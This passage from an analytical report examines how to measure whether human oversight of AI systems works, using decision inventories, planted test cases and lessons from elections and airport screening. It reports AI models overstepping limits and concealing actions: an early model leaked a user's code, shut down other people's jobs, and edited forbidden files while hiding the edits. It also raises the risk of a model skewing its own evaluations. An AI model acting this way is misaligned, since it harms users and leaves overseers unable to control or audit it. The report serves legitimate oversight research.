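Poland's constitution likewise bars urgent treatment for tax bills, election laws and laws on the structure of public authorities. But as Rogers explains, governments can still save time by handing their own bills to friendly members, because private members' bills usually skip consultation and impact assessment. In the first full year of rule by the Law and Justice party, over 40% of Polish bills were private members' bills, up from 15% and 13% in the two previous terms. Similarly, an AI company whose rules require a full review only for a "release" could avoid one by calling a new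 model an "update" or a "preview", so an observer should ask who assigns the label.

Bundling has a related effect, because the overseer sees everything but can't refuse one part without losing the rest. Governments use it when they put an unpopular measure into a large bill that members want to pass, and offer a single yes-or-no vote. A coding agent's forty-step plan can put its user in the same position, and so can a release that combines an urgent security fix with a risky new capability.

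### Whether the review comes in time

Rules about time can set "points of no return", a phrase Rogers quotes from the political scientists Schedler and Santiso. For an AI model, that point may come well before public launch.

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its own account of the model's tests and risks. The company had been worried enough about the model's abilities that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to wide internal use on February 24. The model passed, but during later internal use one early version posted a user's internal code on a public page against the user's wishes. Another, which a researcher had asked to stop a single evaluation, shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Anthropic wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed these versions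 internally, partly because its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

A review held only before public release would have come too late for the leaked code. When developers use a model internally first, an observer should also look for a review before internal use, and ask how long it lasted and what it could realistically test.

Individual users face the same problem on a smaller scale. In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are monitoring the agent, which is plausible. But an interruption helps only if it comes before the damage, and while a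 user can stop an agent partway through rewriting a program, they probably can't stop it from sending an email once it has started.

With releases, the usual danger is a launch date set before the review began. Suppose testing takes ten days, fixing a serious fault takes another ten, and the company has promised to launch fourteen days after the testers receive the model. A serious fault found on the last day of testing would leave only four days for the repair. The reviewers could still object, but everyone would see them as the cause of the delay.

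Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to rush their tests of GPT-4o in 2024 so that the company could keep its May launch date, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report in which people involved said they had days to test the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

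Robinson's account is the most useful of the three because he gave it under his own name and was in a position to know. However, he was judging a culture rather than documenting one review. None of the three accounts identifies a particular fault that more time would have caught. A short review may also be good enough if the testers have automated much of their work.

Dated records would be better evidence than testimony. An observer should check when the company first told partners or its marketing staff the launch date, when testers received the version that would ship, and when decision-makers received the findings. If no review in several years has changed a launch date, either the models were always ready or the dates were never open to change.

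### Who supplies the evidence

Legislators without staff have to rely on what ministers tell them, so Rogers recommends paying for research staff for the opposition and having opposition members chair the main oversight committees. The overseer of an AI system may similarly have to rely on what the operator, and also the AI, tells them.

Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

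If a test crashes, an engineer may ask the model to repair the code that runs it. The repaired code could also change how the test counts a partial success, lowering the model's score on a dangerous capability below the threshold. The engineer sees that the test works and moves on, and the people who approve the release read the score in a report. The model needn't have any bad intentions, since an honest bug would do the same damage.

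Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, arguing that models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from the evaluation process whose reliability was in question. Outside testers also examined the model, which helps. But Anthropic later reported that in rare cases early versions of Mythos Preview concealed things they had done. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the version history, so an overseer relying on that history would have missed them. Anthropic found no clear cases of this kind in the final version.

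The decision process for Opus 4.6 had some independence. Three specialist teams tested the model and summarised their findings in a report, a separate stress-testing team criticised the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. This is better than a single team assessing its own work, but everyone involved worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

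The evidence was also becoming more subjective. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model can automate AI research if it scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

An overseer can depend less on the results it is given without repeating every test. It could have people outside the release team rerun a random sample of the tests, using a copy of the test code that the model has never touched, and compare the scores. It could also read some of the raw transcripts behind the summary. Similarly, a user approving a coding agent's plan can check the actual commands from time to time, because the agent also wrote the description of what they do.

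### Building the inventory

An observer can turn these questions into an inventory of decisions, which should start from the AI system's capabilities and logged actions. An inventory that starts from approval records will omit the decisions that never came up for approval, which are the ones it is supposed to find.

Each type of decision then needs a measure of its stakes. Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A scale like this ranks harms but doesn't show how much worse one is than another, and leaking all the source code may be a thousand times worse than deleting a few rows. To weight decisions, the observer has to estimate the harm directly, in money or hours of repair, or at least choose weights that rise steeply with the score.

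Related actions should be scored together. Copying customer records to a temporary folder, compressing them and uploading the file may each look harmless, but together they amount to a data leak.

The last column shows how often a human who could stop the action saw it before the point of no return. Reviews after the fact and notifications don't count. Rogers repeats a story that Thomas Reed, Speaker of the US House of Representatives in the 1890s, told opposition members of a committee that his side had "decided to perpetrate the following outrage" and wanted them to have due notice. An overseer who receives an alert as the agent acts is in much the same position.

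Weighted coverage is then

coverage = Σ (number × weight × share reviewed in time) ÷ Σ (number × weight)

Suppose a company's coding agents take 10,000 actions in a month:

| Type of action | Number | Weight of each | Share reviewed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a local file | 9,000 | 1 | 95% |
| Change a shared test server | 900 | 10 | 60% |
| Change a production database | 90 | 100 | 30% |
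| Publish or send data outside the company | 10 | 1,000 | 10% |

People reviewed 9,118 of the 10,000 actions in time, so the company could truthfully report 91% coverage. Weighted by stakes, coverage is 17,650 ÷ 37,000, or about 48%. If timestamps show that 18 of the 27 database reviews happened after the change went live, weighted coverage falls to 43%.

By the same calculation, checking the other nine outgoing transfers would raise coverage from 48% to 72%. Checking the 450 unreviewed local edits instead would take fifty times as many reviews and raise coverage from 48% to about 49%.

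The weights are guesses, and the coverage figure depends heavily on them. If each level is five times as serious as the one below it, rather than ten, the original coverage is 71%. If it is twenty times as serious, coverage is 27%. An operator can choose weights that produce a good number, so an observer should insist on seeing the rows as well as the total. In this example, the rows show that nine out of ten outgoing transfers went unreviewed, whatever the weights.

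Even an accurate coverage figure may overstate the chance that a bad action reaches the overseer, because it counts good and bad actions alike. If people send their doubtful requests through routes without review, the bad actions will cluster there. Comparing past incidents with the inventory is a partial check. If most incidents came from types of action that people rarely review, bad actions reach the overseer less often than the coverage figure suggests.

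A board or regulator may have only a handful of decisions a year, too few for percentages to be useful. The inventory can instead list each decision with the dates when internal use began, outside testers got access, the company announced the launch, the company loosened a safeguard, and the overseer first saw the evidence.

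## Testing whether reviewers recognise a bad case

An inventory may show that people saw 95% of an agent's file edits in time, but not whether they would have noticed a harmful one. The most direct test is to slip known bad cases among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have tested X-ray screeners this way for more than twenty years, and in 2026 Anthropic tried it on people approving an AI agent's commands.

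### Why reviewers stop noticing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Even alert, careful reviewers can show it. People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, so a suggestion influences them more if they see it before forming their own view.

Approval fatigue, the carelessness that comes from clicking "approve" over and over, can set in within a single session, but skill fades more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As machines take over more of a job, the human operator gets less practice at it and loses track of what the system is doing. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, but automation has left them less prepared to handle those failures, which tend to be rare and difficult.

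In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing an AI agent wears away the attention and expertise needed to oversee it. For example, they cite research on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, so the developers have little reason to drop them.

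Their paper is a position paper, and the evidence is stronger for some steps of its argument than for others. Researchers have documented for decades that people monitor reliable machines poorly. The evidence that AI agents erode people's skills is newer and often indirect. For example, one study they cite measured brain connectivity while people wrote essays with a chatbot, which is a very different task from approving shell commands.

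One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That makes learning harder but doesn't rule it out. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, although they also let it run unchecked more often.

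A test can partly separate these causes. If fatigue is the problem, reviewers should catch fewer bad cases late in a session and recover after a break. If they have lost skill, a break won't help, and they will also do badly when they work without the AI. If the cause is automation bias, they should judge bad cases better alone than after seeing the AI's answer.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

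Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. They used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt could not run anything dangerous.

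The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

The testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. The testers therefore caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 89% to just under 90%. Six is a small number, but these results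 give no sign that people and the classifier tend to miss different commands.

With over a thousand testers, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs only from about 12% to 16%, so chance is not much of a worry. It is less clear whether the testers behaved like real users. They were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do any harm. A developer working on their own project might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated sometimes try harder than usual.

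The company also had an interest in the result, since the experiment supported its decision to make auto mode the default and appeared in the announcement of that decision. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier blocked, so we can't tell how much of the classifier's 89% comes from good judgment and how much from a readiness to block.

The decline over a session also needs some caution, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. If so, the 5% partly reflects the kind of person who got that far. The classifier's steady rate at least suggests that the late commands were no harder to recognise. Ordinary Claude Code users reject about 3% of all permission prompts. These are different people in a different setting, but if the two figures are comparable, then after 50 prompts testers were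 hardly more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than any other.

Even with these caveats, the result counts against relying on users to approve individual commands. If real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them. But the testers were approving a stream of short technical requests while trying to get something else done, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about how well a specialist would review a single case with time to think.

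### Doctors with a failing assistant

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

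As the AI got worse, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This did not help in this trial, although many researchers recommend this kind of "cognitive forcing" and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi include it among their remedies. In the last block, the people who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. But from the second block on, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, because they changed more correct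 answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants' confidence in their own judgment dropped earlier than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy had not changed. Because they had read that the AI was 96% accurate, they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

The doctors did better than the headline figures suggest, because they responded to the AI's mistakes to some extent. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means that they rejected 58% of the wrong answers. In the first block, they rejected between 10% and 21% of the right answers, depending on whether they caught the one wrong answer in that block. But with only two possible answers, someone tossing a coin would have rejected half of the AI's errors.

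The trial has several weaknesses as a model of real oversight. The blocks always came in the same order. In the last one, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra warning sign, so it is unclear which change caused the final drop. Participants had no patient to examine and no other tests to consult. A real diagnostic system would also seldom go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be harder to notice.

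In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time, but the doctors working with it were right only 81% of the time. Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: the human takes over when the AI fails, catches its errors, or, together with the AI, does better than either would alone. A reviewer who meets the second standard by catching some errors can still fail the third by rejecting too many correct answers.

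Reviewers can also give an AI's advice too little weight, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence that they are reviewing carefully. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference summary, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet its advice did not improve their average accuracy because they discounted it too heavily, which Rajpurkar calls "automation neglect".

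### Threat images at airports

Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work a whole career without seeing one, and people become worse at finding things they rarely encounter. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of roughly 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener doesn't notice the threat, the system records a miss. This lets the airport measure how often screeners detect threats, while giving them practice and a reason to stay alert.

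In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on projected images predict how well they detect real threats. They analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The scores did measure a real ability, since screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

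Projected images also overstated the screeners' performance. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected images. Some of those images are unrealistically easy, and in earlier research at an international airport, screeners thought about a third looked artificial. A score of 90% on projected images doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Scores on planted AI commands are probably inflated too, since a tester who writes a "dangerous" command will tend to make it look dangerous.

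Buser and colleagues also asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They use a statistic called reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. By the formula, 200 would give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82, which is more suitable if the result affects someone's job. The number of images needed to reach 0.7 grew from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last as average scores rose, because the test can't distinguish the very good from the good when nearly everyone scores above 90%. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they got to know the pictures, and the data can't separate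 the two.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that American airports had not sent complete projected-image results to the national database in any of the six years it examined, largely because of software problems. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, concluded that one of its two covert testing programmes had probably reported pass rates higher than the screeners' true performance, and then hired a contractor to run independent tests. An organisation that tests its own reviewers can therefore get inflated results without intending to, so an observer should ask who collected the results and whether any are missing.

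Approving software commands is also a different job from screening bags. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the screeners' job was to find threats, and they rotated between positions about every 20 minutes. A developer approving commands has usually had no training in spotting threats and is mainly thinking about the program. *Session duration of the X-ray screening task up for debate* (Buser and Sterchi, 2018) describes a much gentler early decline than the one in Anthropic's experiment. Screeners' detection rate dropped by 2% and then fell increasingly fast as the shift went on. The paper also reports that even short breaks can restore attention.

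### How to run planted cases

The cases should resemble mistakes the system actually makes. Good sources include past incidents, near misses and the shortcuts reviewers take. If developers trust any code that passes its tests, some planted changes should pass every test and still delete the wrong customer's records. The cases should also vary in difficulty. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a set of checked-luggage images for which police experts chose 64 explosive devices and combined each with eight bags, from easy to hard. Scores from these images were much more consistent than scores from a standard cabin-bag set that nearly everyone found easy.

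Each planted case also needs a harmless counterpart. The checked-luggage set included every bag both with and without the device, so the airport could count false alarms as well as misses. For a coding agent, the pair might be a command that deletes a temporary folder and the same command applied to a folder of live customer data. A reviewer who rejects both is reacting to the word "delete" and has not distinguished the dangerous command from the safe one.

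Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which cases are planted. They can know that the operator runs such tests, just as airport screeners know they are tested, and it is fairer to tell them. But the planted cases must arrive at random times, in the usual format and through the usual channel. If they come from an unfamiliar account, or always on a Monday, the test soon measures whether reviewers can spot planted cases. Reviewers also talk to each other, so the tester should retire a case once several people have seen it.

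A test case must not be able to do any damage if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic's method works well for commands, since it changed only what the tester saw. Other decisions need a barrier between the approval and its consequences. A planted loan application, for example, should belong to a fictional applicant and have no working bank account behind it. A second barrier is sensible in case the first fails. Someone on the incident team also needs to know about the test, because a reviewer who spots the bad case may raise the alarm. Afterwards the system should return the real request for a proper decision, just as the airport screener has to look at the bag again.

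Tests should continue for as long as the approval process does. Placing test cases at random points in a session shows whether attention fades, and repeating the tests over months may reveal a loss of skill. It also helps to give reviewers a few cases without the AI's suggestion. In the heart-sound trial, only the participants' unaided answers showed that they could still judge the sounds and were deferring to the machine.

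If people notice threats more readily when threats are common, permanent testing with planted cases will also make reviewers better at the real task, which is mostly welcome. But then the measured rate applies only while the testing continues. If an operator plants cases for one month and reports a good score, its reviewers may perform worse once the tests stop.

Someone other than the reviewers' manager should keep the answer key and the scores. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who recommend planted errors, warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people treat it as a target. If reviewers lose pay for each planted case they miss, their safest course is to reject anything unusual. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest responding to a missed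 case with a break, a change of task or retraining. Similarly, managers at US airports must check projected-image results every month and send anyone below a target score for further training, according to GAO.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a company plants 30 bad cases and 30 harmless twins among its reviewers' normal work, with these results:

| Difficulty | Bad cases rejected | Harmless twins rejected |
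|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Medium | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Hard | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The reviewers caught 24 of 30, or 80%. Thirty cases are only a sample, so their true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

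(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval here is about 63% to 90%. The company can rule out that its reviewers approve everything, but not that they miss more than a third of bad cases. If they had caught 240 of 300, the interval would be about 75% to 84%. Even reviewers who catch 30 out of 30 may miss one bad case in ten.

The formula assumes that the 30 results are independent. If three people reviewed ten cases each and one of them missed all six, the company has mostly learned about one person, and the interval understates the true uncertainty. Spreading the cases over many reviewers, as Anthropic did with one each, is better. This measures the process well but provides almost no information about any individual. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day, one of them planted, would need about five months of working days to produce the 100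 results that gave airport scores a reliability of 0.7.

The 80% also depends on the mix of cases. The company chose equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones, but real failures may not occur in those proportions. If half are hard, 30% medium and 20% easy, the expected rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 100%, or 72%. An operator can raise its score by planting easier cases, so an observer should ask for the results at each level. Those results are even less certain than the overall rate, since catching five out of ten hard cases is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

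The harmless twins show whether reviewers can tell bad cases from harmless ones or are just cautious. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend measures that combine the rejection rates for both kinds of case, such as *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). This is the bad-case rate minus the harmless-case rate, after each is converted to a position on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who rejects 80% of bad cases and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Rejecting 40% of harmless cases instead lowers the score to about 1.1, and a reviewer who rejects both kinds equally often scores zero.

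Even a modest false-alarm rate can overwhelm a review process when bad cases are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. These reviewers would stop eight of them but also reject 999 harmless ones, about 125 for every harmful one stopped. Most operators would soon press reviewers to object less, or reviewers would learn to do so themselves, and the catch rate would fall. The company should therefore ask for human approval only where harm is more likely or more serious.

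Detecting a decline takes more cases than measuring a level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one Anthropic reported, from 17% to 5%, a company would need roughly 100 planted cases early in sessions and another 100 late. For a drop from 80% to 70%, it would need nearly 300 in each group. A small office may never collect that many, so it should probably give its reviewers breaks without waiting for proof that they need them.

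The tester can then combine this result with the inventory. In the earlier example, reviewers saw 48% of the agents' actions in time, weighted by the harm each could do. If they reject 80% of the bad actions they see, they would stop at most about 38% of the potential harm, even if their decisions were never overruled. This estimate assumes that bad actions are no more likely than good ones to escape review. Planted cases can't test that assumption because the tester puts them straight in front of the reviewer.

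This arithmetic doesn't work for a board that approves three releases a year. A fake release would take months to prepare, and the directors would know about it. A company could instead plant errors in the documents that the board's advisers review, such as a test score that doesn't match the underlying data, and correct them before the board decides. That would show whether anyone checks the evidence, but not whether the directors can recognise a model that is too dangerous to release.

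### What nobody can plant

Someone has to know in advance that a planted case is bad, whether it is a dangerous command or an abnormal heart sound, so the test covers only harms that somebody already understands. A reviewer with a perfect score may still approve an AI system's action if it does damage in a way no expert has thought of.

An observer can partly test whether reviewers would recognise unfamiliar harms by leaving one category of harm out of their training and then testing them on it. If people trained on data leaks and deleted files also notice a command that quietly switches off a backup, they are probably thinking about consequences and not just matching patterns. Old incidents that surprised everyone can serve the same purpose, provided that the reviewers haven't heard of them and see only the information available at the time. Both methods can only test for harms the tester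 already knows about.

Planted cases are also poor at testing questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether a lender's model treats a group of applicants unfairly. The tester can record how often reviewers disagree with one another, but has no agreed answer to score them against. And some failures are visible only across many decisions. Each of the AI's wrong answers about a heart sound looked like an ordinary mistake, and most of the doctors never realised that the mistakes were accumulating. To address this, an operator must either test reviewers with a planted sequence of worsening outputs, as Schlicker and colleagues did, or have someone who sees all the cases monitor error rates.

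A low score on planted cases is more informative than a high one. Reviewers who miss obvious dangers are unlikely to do better with subtle or new ones. A high score shows only that reviewers can recognise known problems and will reject them when no customer is waiting for the release and no manager has promised a date for it.

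## Finding out whether an objection would be made and obeyed

A reviewer who recognises a dangerous release may still not object, and the company may go ahead even if the reviewer does. Planted cases reveal little about either problem, because nobody loses anything when a reviewer rejects one. People who study elections face a similar problem. A government that wins every election may be popular, or it may hold elections only because it is sure to win them, and the results look the same. Researchers therefore ask whether the incumbent can lose, and whether it would leave office if it did.

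### Rulers who have never lost

*Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996) sorted the regimes of 141 countries between 1950 and 1990 into democracies and dictatorships. Co-author Adam Przeworski had written that "Democracy is a system in which parties lose elections", and the paper applied this literally. In a real contest, somebody in the government might lose, the winner takes office, and the losers can try again next time. The paper also describes how El Salvador's dictator announced the country's first free election in 1929 with a decree that stationed soldiers at the polling places "in case the Opposition wins".

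Most regimes were easy to classify, but Botswana wasn't. It had regular elections, several parties, little repression and no serious allegations of fraud, yet one party had governed since independence, with more than three-quarters of the seats. Botswana might have been like Japan, where a party that had governed for decades finally lost and left office, or like Malaysia, where the ruling coalition did badly in 1969, closed parliament and rewrote the rules to prevent another such result.

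Their answer was the alternation rule, which counts a regime as a dictatorship if the ruling party has never lost an election since taking office and either has held office for more than two terms or first took office without an election. If the party later loses and leaves, they reclassify its whole time in office under the same rules as democratic.

Alvarez and colleagues knew that the rule would misclassify some real democracies, but they preferred that error to counting false democracies as real ones. Politicians who would cancel an election they expected to lose look democratic as long as they expect to win, so a list of countries with regular elections will include too many false democracies. The data also suggested that the rule would usually be right. A ruling party with more than two-thirds of the seats had only about a 12% chance of losing office through an election. The rule determined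 the classification of 389 of the study's 4,730 country-years, or 8%, and Alvarez and colleagues invited readers who preferred the other error to reclassify those cases.

Botswana was one of the exceptions. In October 2024 the ruling party won 4 of 61 seats, according to Kujenga Amani's *Democratic Governance and Electoral Transitions in Botswana* (2025). The president conceded before the final results were in, ending 58 years of one-party rule, as Motseta (2024) reported in *Seismic change in Botswana*. Under the alternation rule, Botswana now counts as a democracy since independence, provided the electoral rules stayed the same. But the party might not have given up power in 1988, when a specialist quoted by Alvarez and colleagues thought it could well abandon elections if it faced defeat. Kujenga Amani still describes the earlier period as a façade of democracy.

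The rule's errors are also systematic. Knutsen and Wig (2015), in *Government Turnover and the Effects of Regime Type*, point out that voters seldom remove a government during an economic boom. The rule therefore tends to count fast-growing young democracies as dictatorships, which makes democracy look worse for growth than it is.

An alternation rule for AI would treat an approval process as ceremonial until someone had refused something the operator badly wanted and the operator had obeyed. The rule would be unfair to careful operators for a similar reason, since reviewers who see only safe proposals have little to refuse. The absence of such a refusal should count for more when there have been more occasions for one.

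Suppose an observer initially thinks a process is equally likely to be binding or ceremonial. Over three years with several risky releases, a binding process might have a 60% chance of producing at least one costly refusal. A ceremonial one might have a 5% chance, since companies sometimes make a show of obeying. If the observer finds such a refusal, the probability that the process is binding rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.05), or 92%. If they find none, it falls to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.95), or 30%. But if nearly all the releases were safe, even a binding process might have had only a 10% chance of producing a costly refusal. If the chance for a ceremonial process is still 5%, finding none lowers the probability from 50% to just 49%.

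### Elections that could be lost

Hyde and Marinov (2012), in *Which Elections Can Be Lost?*, object to inferring competition from results. Some researchers treat an election as uncompetitive if the president wins more than 70% of the vote. But a popular leader can win by that much honestly, and a dishonest one who knows the threshold can fake a smaller victory. Hyde and Marinov illustrate the problem with a simple model. If *x* is the share of the vote an incumbent would win in a fair election and *β* is the amount of bias in his favour, his official share is

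official share = *x*^(1/(1 + *β*))

An official result of 67% could then mean that his actual support among voters was 67% with no bias (*β* = 0), 45% with moderate bias (*β* = 1), or 30% with heavy bias (*β* = 2). A reviewer's approval rate is similarly ambiguous.

They propose three conditions that researchers can check without looking at the result. The government must allow an opposition, more than one party must be legal, and the ballot must offer a choice of candidates. More than 500 of nearly 2,400 first-round national elections between 1945 and 2006 failed at least one condition. In Uzbekistan's 2000 presidential election, for example, the only challenger came from the governing party and admitted voting for the president.

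These are minimum conditions. Iran meets them, although its Guardian Council has rejected most people who applied to run. Hyde and Marinov also don't try to measure whether a losing government would leave. They preferred to include too many elections rather than too few, because later researchers can easily drop a doubtful case but can't recover one that the dataset omits. An observer listing approval processes to investigate could be equally inclusive. Someone deciding whether to rely on one of those processes to stop a dangerous release should be stricter, like Alvarez and colleagues, and treat obedience as unproven until there is evidence for it.

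Similarly, an approval process needs at least someone outside the operator's team who can review the proposal, rules that permit refusal, and a way to refuse. A release form whose only options are "approve" and "approve with comments" lacks the last of these, however carefully reviewers read the proposal.

The comparison with elections is loose, because an overseer usually votes on one proposal rather than choosing between rivals. Chile's 1988 referendum is a closer comparison. Augusto Pinochet was the only candidate, so the vote fails Hyde and Marinov's third condition, yet he lost to the "no" option.

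The developer must also stand to lose something important when reviewers win. *Elections Under Authoritarianism* (Gandhi and Lust-Okar, 2009) reports that most elections in autocracies don't put the regime's survival at stake. Candidates compete to pass government favours on to voters, and rulers may welcome a high turnover of deputies. Similarly, a review team can win dozens of arguments about warning labels without ever putting a launch at risk.

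### What stands behind a refusal

Whether an operator would obey an objection depends largely on what the overseer could do if the operator ignored it. An observer can start by finding out who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseer. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for powerful models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group can object but can't block a decision, and its members work for the company whose leaders may overrule them. An observer should therefore focus on whether the board committee hears directly from the advisory group and has ever reversed a decision by the leadership.

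Like Meng's ministers, an overseer is in a stronger position if it controls something the operator needs. For an AI company, that means the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), the computing power that runs it, the credentials needed to deploy it, and the funding. Suppose a release needs a digital key that only the safety team holds. The team can veto the release only if the company can't replace the key without the team's agreement. If an engineer who reports to the head of product can issue a new key in ten minutes, the team can delay the release only by about that long.

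An operator who can't overrule a refusal may be able to get round it by asking a different approver or changing the question. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability needs extra safeguards even during development, but OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level. An observer should look for requests that someone approved shortly after a colleague had refused them, and for test thresholds that were changed after a model crossed them.

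Objectors also weigh what they personally stand to lose. Someone who delays a launch gets the blame immediately, and if they were right, nobody can point to the harm they prevented. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. But employees who believed the threat had reason to keep quiet whether or not the company meant to carry it out. An observer can ask what happened to the last few people who objected to something important in the two years after they objected, and whether they still attend the meetings where such decisions are made.

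A drill can test some of this. The overseer refuses a randomly chosen request without warning the staff who must carry out the refusal. An observer then records how long the action takes to stop, who tries to get around the refusal, and whether anyone quietly restarts the work the next day. A successful drill shows that the stop button works and that people obey an order that costs the company little, but not that they would obey one that costs it a quarter of its yearly revenue.

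### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no seats on it. Few overseers of an AI company have had more formal power. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

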